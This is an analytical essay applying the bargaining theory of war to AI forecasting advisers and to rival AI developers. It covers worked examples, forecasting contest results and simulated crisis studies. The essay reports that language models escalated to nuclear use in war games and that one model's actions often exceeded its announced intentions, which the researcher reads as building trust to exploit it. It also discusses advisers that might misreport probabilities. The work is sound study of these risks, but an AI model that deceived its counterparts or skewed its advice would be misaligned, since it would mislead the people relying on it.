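# AI forecasting and conflict between rival states and AI developers

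## Why do rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off?

The bargaining theory of war, from political science, explains war as a failure to reach or keep a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In this theory, the main causes are that each side hides part of what it knows about its own strength and determination, and that neither can guarantee it will keep an agreement later. Better forecasting could change both. Leaders may come to rely on AI advisers, meaning AI systems that supply forecasts, assessments of rivals or recommendations. *Computer Says, "War"*, the preface to a special journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, starts from the prospect of such systems being used in that decision. The theory also applies to some extent to AI developers, the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI models, because the heads of several now say publicly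 that the whole field should slow down.

Wars cost lives and money, and they often wreck part of what the two sides are fighting over. Whatever division of territory or influence a war produces, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treated this waste as the central puzzle. He argued that the explanation historians often give for many wars, that leaders judged the likely gains worth the likely losses, shows only that war looked better than the existing state of affairs. It doesn't explain why war looked better than every deal the two sides might have struck instead.

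### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the war's damage. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it gains from any peaceful division that gives it more than 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it gains from any division that gives it more than 0.3 and A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7.

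This set of divisions is the bargaining range. In Fearon's general version, it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war. Its width is the sum of these costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. A change in A's chance of winning shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If that chance rose to 0.8, for example, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9.

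A grievance doesn't produce war by itself either. Suppose A holds only 0.4 of the prize today and would rather fight than accept that. B knows this, and is better off giving A another 0.1 and keeping 0.5 than fighting for an expected 0.3. Robert Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this holds however large the concession has to be. In this simple model, the satisfied side always prefers to buy off the dissatisfied one, as long as fighting destroys something and neither side has hidden information.

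Fearon's result requires three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. The prize must be divisible. Neither side can be risk-seeking, though this condition can be relaxed slightly. In a worked example in the lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war remains when risk-seeking is mild but disappears when it is strong.

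### A gamble on a hidden cost

Now B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. Resolve is the cost and risk a side will bear before it gives way. Costs in this model are relative to how much a side cares about the prize, so a low cost means high resolve. We call B resolute if its cost is 0.1 and irresolute if its cost is 0.3. The resolute B expects 0.3 from war, as before, and accepts any demand up to 0.7. The irresolute B expects only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and accepts any demand up to 0.9.

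A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Only two demands make sense. A can ask for 0.7, which both kinds of B accept, or for 0.9, which only the irresolute B accepts. The resolute B would also reject a demand of 0.8, and A would get less from the irresolute B than by asking for 0.9. If A asks for 0.9 and B is resolute, they fight, and the war is worth 0.5 to A.

| A's demand | If B is irresolute | If B is resolute | A's average result when B is resolute with probability 0.25 | A's average result when B is resolute with probability 0.6 |
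|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (safe) | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 (risky) | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | B fights, A expects 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

If B is resolute with probability q, the risky demand brings A an average of 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q, or 0.9 − 0.4q. This is more than the 0.7 A gets from the safe demand whenever q is below 0.5. At q = 0.25, A therefore makes the risky demand and war follows a quarter of the time, while at q = 0.6 it makes the safe demand and there is no war.

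A knows the odds when it gambles and comes out ahead on average, so the gamble is not a mistake, even though the two sides together lose an expected 0.05 to fighting that a demand of 0.7 would have avoided. The danger of fighting rises with q, the chance of meeting a tough opponent, until it reaches nearly one half. It then drops to zero, because A stops gambling once a tough opponent is likely enough.

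Fearon shows that the pattern also holds when B's possible costs vary continuously, rather than there being just two kinds of B. A's best demand still carries some risk of war so long as A's own costs are not too high. The lecture notes work through a simple case in which B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaged over all possible strengths and costs for A, war then breaks out about 21 per cent of the time. When each side's chance of winning is also private information, the figure rises to about 34 per cent. These percentages depend on distributions chosen for convenience and don't estimate how often real disputes end in war, but the increase shows that doubt about strength adds to the danger that doubt about resolve already creates.

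### Why A cannot simply ask

A would have no reason to gamble if it knew B's cost of fighting, but it can't find out by asking, because B would claim to be resolute either way. Suppose A lowered its demand to 0.7 on hearing that B was resolute. An irresolute B would then make the same claim and keep 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves this more generally for statements that B loses nothing by making. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

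B's knowledge of its own cost is private information, and B has an incentive to misrepresent itself because it can expect to gain by appearing stronger, weaker or more determined than it is. Fearon's explanation requires both conditions, because two sides that only lacked information could solve the problem by talking.

The summer of 1914 is his main example. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government could not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had cabled London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he hid the extent of German support for Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary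 may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become much harder.

Japan faced a different obstacle before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan would have gained by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop the plan from working.

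A state can try to make its claims of strength or resolve believable by sending a costly signal, an act that a state without that strength or resolve would not find worthwhile. Examples include mobilising troops and making a public pledge that a leader could not abandon without disgrace. Such signals do carry information, but often because they raise the danger of war, which a determined state minds less than a hesitant one. Fearon concludes that a rational government may run a real risk of a wasteful war just to show that it is willing to fight one.

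### Promises that will not hold

Even when nothing is hidden, a deal can fail because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This is called a commitment problem. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their promises. If A is growing stronger, it may offer B generous terms today, but B knows that a stronger A will reopen the question. If the coming shift in power is large enough relative to the losses war would bring, B may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, B fears a future attack less than the peace it would have to accept later. He finds some of this in German anxiety about Russian growth before 1914, when a Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, as does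 a concession that itself transfers power, which is how the Finns saw the islands that Stalin demanded in 1939. Powell traces all of these to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

### What the theory leaves out

The model treats each state as a single rational person bargaining over something that can be divided at any point. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Fearon thought this a possible but minor cause of war, since rivals can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell denies that it is a separate cause. If A and B cannot divide their prize, they can still draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for A. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. The obstacle is again a commitment problem, because the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize.

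A more serious omission is that Fearon sets aside the case in which rulers benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm, though he thinks it very important in practice. A reader's comment on the essay *AI prediction services and risks of war* describes an extreme version, in which a dictator may start a war to quell dissent at home and may benefit even from losing it. Such a ruler would go to war even if an AI adviser forecast the defeat perfectly.

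Rivals may also fight because of misperception. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, or two competent staffs of analysts may look at the same facts about weapons and tactics and reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Neither counts as rational disagreement in Fearon's strict sense, which requires different information. But he allows that limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than military secrets do. If leaders reasoned as his model requires, a rival's refusal to back down would make them less confident of victory, and he knew of no clear case of this in any crisis. Leaving out faulty reasoning could be the theory's most important gap for forecasting, since an AI adviser might correct bad reasoning without uncovering any secret.

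### What an adviser might predict

"Better forecasting" covers several different achievements, and they enter the bargain at different points.

An AI adviser might tell a government what a war would cost it and how much it stands to gain. In the example, if A learned that its own cost was 0.3 rather than 0.1, war would be worth only 0.3 to it, and it would gamble only if the chance of a resolute B was below one third. But Jon Lindsay's *The More Dismal Science* (2024), which applies the bargaining model to military AI, argues that AI can help leaders evaluate intelligence and scenarios but cannot judge for them what is worth killing and dying for.

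Uncertainty about a rival's present strength can leave both sides optimistic about winning, which shrinks the range of deals both would accept and can eliminate it. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal satisfies both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2, as when A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. Some kinds of strength are easier to assess than others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that satellites and public records give a fair idea of a rival's data-centre capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running inside.

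Resolve, the unknown in the gamble above, depends on a few people, who may not have made up their minds. Learning about a rival's aims can also end a state's interest in a deal. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that nothing it could accept would be enough. He argues that models in which complete information always brings peace cannot explain such a case.

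A forecast of shifts in power can affect the commitment problem. It may give two rivals time to work out an arrangement, but it may also alert the declining side to a reason to attack.

### States and AI developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Any of these companies could have slowed down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to slowing down, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according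 to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Each company might prefer joint restraint to a race but has reason to doubt that the others would keep to it.

Unlike states, AI developers have no armies and can't take a rival's share of the market by force. Their equivalent of war is a race, whose harms include rushed work and neglected precautions. Some of those harms fall on people outside the race, so a deal that suited every developer might still be a poor one for everybody else.

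Developers are also subject to law. Lindsay contrasts commerce, which relies on contracts and courts, with war, which has neither. Two companies can sign an agreement and sue over a breach, but a court can also forbid the agreement. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs object to the agreement, not to each company deciding on its own to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while Altman said that the work could begin without one. The question was still unsettled two months later, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026)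 whether such cooperation needs special protection.

Developers already cooperate on narrower matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But American courts have little power over a developer in China, so American and Chinese developers are in much the same position toward each other as rival states. Amodei concedes in his essay that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

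### The question of direction

Better prediction could make rivals less likely to fight, since private information is one of the theory's two main causes of war, but there are reasons to doubt that it will. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that bargaining fails because of strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not fix it by default. *AI prediction services and risks of war* adds that states may respond to better prediction by creating new uncertainty. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows formally that in some games an informed AI helper leaves the side it is helping worse off than it would be without one. In one such game, the AI cannot credibly promise to stay silent, because once it has seen the facts it has an incentive to disclose them.

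Much may depend on who holds the forecast. Public information, which all sides have and know that the others have, could work quite differently from one-sided information, which improves what one side knows but not what its rival knows. Lindsay considers power, costs, demands and uncertainty, finds that AI could affect each in different ways, and calls the overall effect indeterminate. That conclusion is too general to help much in deciding whether to build, buy or share a forecasting system. A government or company would need to know whether better forecasting changes its own stakes, its rival's strength, its rival's resolve or the coming shifts of power, and whether that change makes a deal easier or harder to reach.

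## How well can AI predict what rivals will do?

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Predicting a rival's actions is harder for a government, because they depend on a few people who may be hiding their plans or may not have any yet. There is much less evidence that AI can predict what such people will do.

### Forecasting contests

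The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for people and bots. The bots are programs that research questions and give probabilities without human help. Entrants get new topical questions each week, and the autumn 2026 season offers $5,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). Some questions concern conflict. In the summer of 2025, entrants estimated the chances of a military coup in Thailand before September and of another Israeli strike on Iran's military.

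On 20 August 2026, shortly before the cup's summer season closed, a bot called laertes led with about 661 points to 621 for the best human. Bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who was working with an AI forecasting company. When the season ended in September, AI systems had taken first and second place. No AI had won the cup before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, a bot that Metaculus had built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a news search came 37th of 551. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Comparing the two years somewhat overstates the progress, because the recent winners are specialised systems and the 2025 bot was a general model with a simple prompt.

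Luck can decide who tops a leaderboard, so Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between bots and professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for ten bots, which it picked by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer. The subjects ranged from economics and sport to geopolitics and nuclear risk. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

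The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. For example, on a yes-or-no question, the score would be about −20 if the bots gave the actual outcome a 65 per cent chance and the professionals gave it 80 per cent. If the bots had instead given it 79.8 per cent, the score would be −0.26. The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

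| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Bots closed most of their gap with professional forecasters between the second quarter of 2025, when 54 bot-makers competed on Metaculus, and the following spring. The change since then is too small to distinguish from chance. The last two rounds also don't prove that bots and professionals are equal. With only 99 shared questions, the spring data are consistent with anything from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

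In the summer round, four of the ten professional forecasters still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score, to −12.08 when all 274 were included. A government that found many AI systems in agreement would therefore have less reason for confidence than one that had picked a few with good records.

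The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy.) But on that test's questions where forecasters could see a prediction market's price, 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it, according to *The copier line*. An AI system can score well there by staying close to what a crowd already believes. A government worried about a rival's secret decision may have no informed crowd to follow.

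### What makes an adversary harder

Tesla's deliveries, which the company publishes every quarter, are easier to forecast than a hostile government's actions. The government may hide what it does, has fewer comparable past actions on record, and may change its plans to prove a forecaster wrong.

Wars between any two states are rare, so a forecaster has few past cases to learn from, and those may involve different leaders and weapons. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for nearly every question in a contest, but a forecaster who applies it to war will fail to predict an attack, even after being right year after year.

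The AI system may also lack access to the facts that matter most. Troop orders, the true state of an arsenal and a leader's private conversations rarely appear in the news. A system that reasons better will get more out of the public record, but it can't recover facts that were never made public. If the rival's leader has not yet decided what to do, a forecast of 60 per cent might be the best any forecaster could give.

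Rivals also react. If a state receives a warning and reinforces its border, the attacker may call off the attack, which makes a correct warning look false. A rival may also try to defeat the forecast through deception or by acting less predictably. Suppose an attacker can come through either of two mountain passes and the defender can guard only one. An AI system that has learned the attacker's habits might pick the right pass 80 per cent of the time. The attacker can reduce that to 50 per cent by tossing a coin to choose the pass, and extra data will not raise it again. If one pass is the better route, a coin toss will sometimes send the attacker through the worse one. Real rivals will therefore not always choose at random, but they can when the stakes are high enough.

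Leaders also tend to need conditional forecasts, which differ from the ones in contests because they predict what a rival would do if the leader took a particular action. In the gamble described earlier, state A had to choose between demanding 0.7 and 0.9 of a prize. To choose well, it must know what B would do if A demanded 0.9. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind the top human forecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement.

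Even an accurate conditional forecast might mislead A. States probably make their boldest demands of rivals they already believe to be weak. The historical record would then show that bold demands usually succeed, and a forecaster who learned from it would underrate the danger of making one of a strong rival. A needs to know the effect of the demand itself, which is hard to measure because nobody can replay a crisis with one thing changed. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change a single move and see what happens. It is still unclear whether skill at forecasting in the game carries over to real governments.

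AI developers face a similar problem because they most want to predict each other's technical progress. According to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated the speed of that progress every year, although some experts deny that AI is a special case. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

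### The arithmetic of rare wars

Rare events are hard to predict, even for a very good forecaster. Suppose that war begins in 0.5 per cent of pair-years, where a pair-year is one pair of states over one year. Suppose also that an AI alarm catches 95 per cent of these wars and goes off falsely in 5 per cent of the peaceful pair-years. With these illustrative numbers, the alarm would perform as follows over 100,000 pair-years.

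| | War begins | Peace holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 4,975 | 5,450 |
| No alarm | 25 | 94,525 | 94,550 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

War follows 475 of the 5,450 alarms, or about 9 per cent. A leader who mobilised at every alarm would mobilise against more than ten peaceful rivals for each one that was about to fight. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5 per cent, less than a tenth of its current level.

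The alarm is still useful. When it sounds, the estimated risk rises from 0.5 per cent to 9 per cent, which might justify a closer look or a telephone call. When it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.03 per cent. The danger lies in treating the alarm as a firm prediction of conflict. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its value. The alarm is right in 95 per cent of pair-years, while a rule that always predicted peace would be right in 99.5 per cent but would never warn of a conflict.

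Continuing wars are far easier to predict. If a war already under way has an 80 per cent chance of lasting into the next year, about 99 per cent of the same alarm's warnings would be correct. A forecasting system tested on new and continuing conflicts together can therefore score very well while adding little for new conflicts, where warning matters most.

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, centres on the difference between predicting continued fighting and predicting outbreaks in countries that have been at peace. Outbreaks are harder to predict because recent violence is a strong predictor of more violence, and these countries have had little or none. Mueller and Rauh used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic, and fed the topics into a statistical model of conflict risk. The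 news helped predict outbreaks where a country's own history of violence was of little use, but they remained much harder to predict than continued fighting. This work mostly concerns violence inside countries, and wars between states give a model even fewer cases to learn from.

The AI benchmarks do little to fill this gap. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a dataset of political violence and protest, such as whether a country will have more violent events in the coming weeks than its recent average. A system could do well on these questions without ever foreseeing a new war. In the best-known successful forecast of an invasion, Metaculus users correctly predicted the date of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but only two weeks ahead, when Russian troops had already massed at the border and the chance of war was far above any base rate.

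### Language models in simulated crises

Real crises are scarce, so researchers have put language models into invented ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each in simulations with eight fictional countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and distinguished little between different kinds of opponent. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

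Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, and moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

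Payne ranked the actions on a ladder and gave each a number, which the models were not shown. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450. Occasionally, a random accident pushed an action higher up the ladder than the model had chosen, and only the affected side was told.

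| Model | Games in which it reached nuclear use or beyond | Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's move | Average forecast error, in points | Actions that matched its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 66% | 85 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 59% | 97 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 51% | 149 | 50% |

At least one side crossed the nuclear threshold in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a drastic but lesser move by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, including a minimal one.

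The forecasts look respectable on average. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its rivals, Gemini too little, and Claude had almost no bias either way. But some forecasts failed at the worst moments. In one game with a fixed end, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, sometimes doing less than it announced. Gemini treated this as a settled habit and forecast an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, because it was behind and had almost no time left. Payne counts a second game as a similar failure, though less convincingly. In that game, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, but GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

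GPT-5.2 generally played differently when time was short. In open-ended games it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A rival that had studied only the open-ended games would have badly mispredicted how it played under a deadline, despite having plenty of accurate data. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

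Claude was the most successful at misleading others. When its actions were low on the escalation ladder, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Higher up, its actions exceeded its announcements 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and its rivals failed to adjust even though they could see its record. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust to exploit it. The pattern alone doesn't establish that, since a model that simply became more aggressive after making its announcement would produce a similar pattern.

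Nuclear use seldom made the other side retreat. Payne's main text puts the rate at 18 per cent and the appendix puts it at 14 per cent, based on only 28 cases. Payne also suggests that believing a rival's threats can speed up escalation, citing a game between two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible. They reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. With one game of each kind, the contrast suggests only that the effect of credibility depends on what the rival is expected to do.

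### From the game to real advice

The rules of Payne's game explain some of this aggression. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. Damage from fighting weakened a side's forces but didn't count against its final result. The players had almost no bargaining range, as bargaining theory defines it, because one side's gain was the other's loss and no move let them agree on a division and stop. A refusal to concede is less surprising under those rules than it would be in a crisis where both countries stood to lose cities. The rates of nuclear use therefore can't be used to estimate what the models would recommend to a real government.

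A related objection is that the Cold War setting cued the models to behave as they did. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. This shows that the choice of model matters, so two governments with different AI advisers might receive different advice from the same facts. However, the three styles might not persist if the rules changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control, where restraint brings more benefit.

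The models in the game were also players, while in a government they would be advisers, whom a leader may question or ignore. The game's lessons for testing still apply. A model that is cautious in one set of trials may not be in another, and a model can describe a danger correctly and then forecast that it will not happen.

### The adviser and the leader

Governments already use AI for assessments of this kind. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer model to judge how it stood against the United States. In January 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Payne notes that armed forces use AI in intelligence analysis and decision support, and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. *Computer Says, "War"* introduces a special issue on the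 decision to go to war. A model can affect that decision without making it if a leader relies on its estimates.

Leaders may rely too much on AI forecasts. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries who could take advice on a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who were not making real decisions about war, so the result may not hold for a head of government with a staff of analysts. But it suggests that a short briefing on how the system works could make a leader's judgement worse.

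A good forecaster can still be a bad adviser if its aims differ from the leader's. Payne suspects that training to please human raters taught GPT-5.2 to prioritise avoiding escalation over winning, though outsiders cannot confirm the cause. In the earlier example, A's leader gains on average from the risky demand whenever the chance of a resolute B is below one half. An adviser that behaves as if war would reduce A's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1 recommends the demand only when that chance is below one third. If the chance is 0.4, a leader who follows the adviser's cautious recommendation gets 0.70 instead of an average of 0.74, but the two countries avoid a 40 per cent risk of war.

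The opposite bias is worse for everyone. An adviser that assumed war caused no losses would recommend the gamble whenever the chance that B was resolute was below two thirds. If that chance were 0.6, a leader who followed the advice would give up a certain 0.70 for an average of 0.66 and a 60 per cent risk of war.

The leader could ask the adviser for just the probability and make the decision without a recommendation. That helps only if the adviser reports the probability honestly, which the leader would have trouble checking. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 comparable cases to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who says 50 per cent when the true probability is 40 per cent. No state has had 200 comparable crises, and thousands of good forecasts about car deliveries would not reveal a bias that appears only in forecasts about war.

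## Does better information make peace more likely?

In the bargaining theory of war, a state with perfect knowledge of its rival would not take gambles like A's in the earlier example. Real forecasters offer only imperfect knowledge, which can make war less likely but can also make it more likely, because it may give a cautious state the confidence to demand more. Information about a government's own stakes works differently, and promotes peace more often than information about its rival does.

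### The case for clarity

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied all international wars since 1700 for *The Causes of War* (1973). His most important claim, according to Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022), is that war starts when two nations disagree about their relative strength. It follows that peace returns once they roughly agree. Kirkus Reviews highlighted a more surprising conclusion, that a clear imbalance of power prevents war better than an even balance does. When two states are closely matched, each can more easily believe it would win.

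Some evidence suggests that better information makes peace more likely. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Tchaouchev, which found that uncertainty about the effectiveness of cannon fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century until battles showed what the new weapons could do. A theoretical model in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) supports the same view for conflicts within a country. In the model, a government that is fairly sure of an opposing group's strength offers it enough to guarantee peace, while a very unsure government risks war.

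The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), extends the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how advanced their rivals are or what they intend. She notes that progress in AI is mostly hidden, whereas missiles can be counted. She compares these years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

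Kreps expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, including how the other side would interpret the move. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulators but follow common rules for testing them and setting their assumptions, since she considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. Rivals would still want different things, but they would expect similar results from each move.

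Kreps concludes from this that fast, fairly open development would be safer than a long period of secrecy. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous. But Kreps can be right about clarity even if he is correct about speed. The weak point in her case for clarity is the assumption that governments will be able to observe things like rivals' test results and the scale of their training. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival doesn't. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also favours common knowledge of AI capabilities, but warns that a country might become more worried as it learns more about an adversary's programme.

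### A forecaster that is right 80 per cent of the time

In the earlier example, A can make a safe demand for 0.7 of the prize or a risky demand for 0.9, and it chooses the risky one when the chance that B is resolute is below one half. In this version, A also has an AI forecaster that identifies B's type correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever type B is.

Suppose first that B is resolute with probability 0.25. Without the forecaster, A always gambles, and the risk of war is 25 per cent. With it, A can update its belief using Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a correct "resolute" forecast by the probability of any "resolute" forecast:

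(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

This is above one half, so A makes the safe demand. If the forecast is "irresolute", the chance that B is in fact resolute is

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

and A gambles. War now requires a resolute B that the forecaster has mistaken for an irresolute one, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.2. The risk of war falls from 25 to 5 per cent.

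Now suppose that B is resolute with probability 0.6. Without the forecaster, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. After a "resolute" forecast, the chance of a resolute B rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, and A still makes the safe demand. After an "irresolute" forecast, it falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

and A now dares to ask for 0.9. The forecast is wrong about a resolute B with probability 0.6 × 0.2, so the risk of war rises from zero to 12 per cent.

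| Chance that B is resolute | Forecaster? | Risk of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 25% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 5% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | No | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 12% | 0.74 | 0.236 |

A gains from the forecaster whether it creates a danger of war or reduces one, and gains more when it creates one. When B is probably resolute, A's average payoff rises by 0.04 while B's falls by 0.064, and the difference of 0.024 is what the two sides lose by fighting. A would therefore buy the forecaster, and B would want to prevent the purchase. Giving B a copy of the forecast wouldn't help, because B already knows its own type and responds only to A's demand.

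More accurate forecasts can create the danger at first, although further improvement eventually removes it. When B is resolute with probability 0.6, A ignores any forecaster that is right less than 60 per cent of the time. Just above that level, A starts to act on forecasts that B is irresolute, although many of them are wrong.

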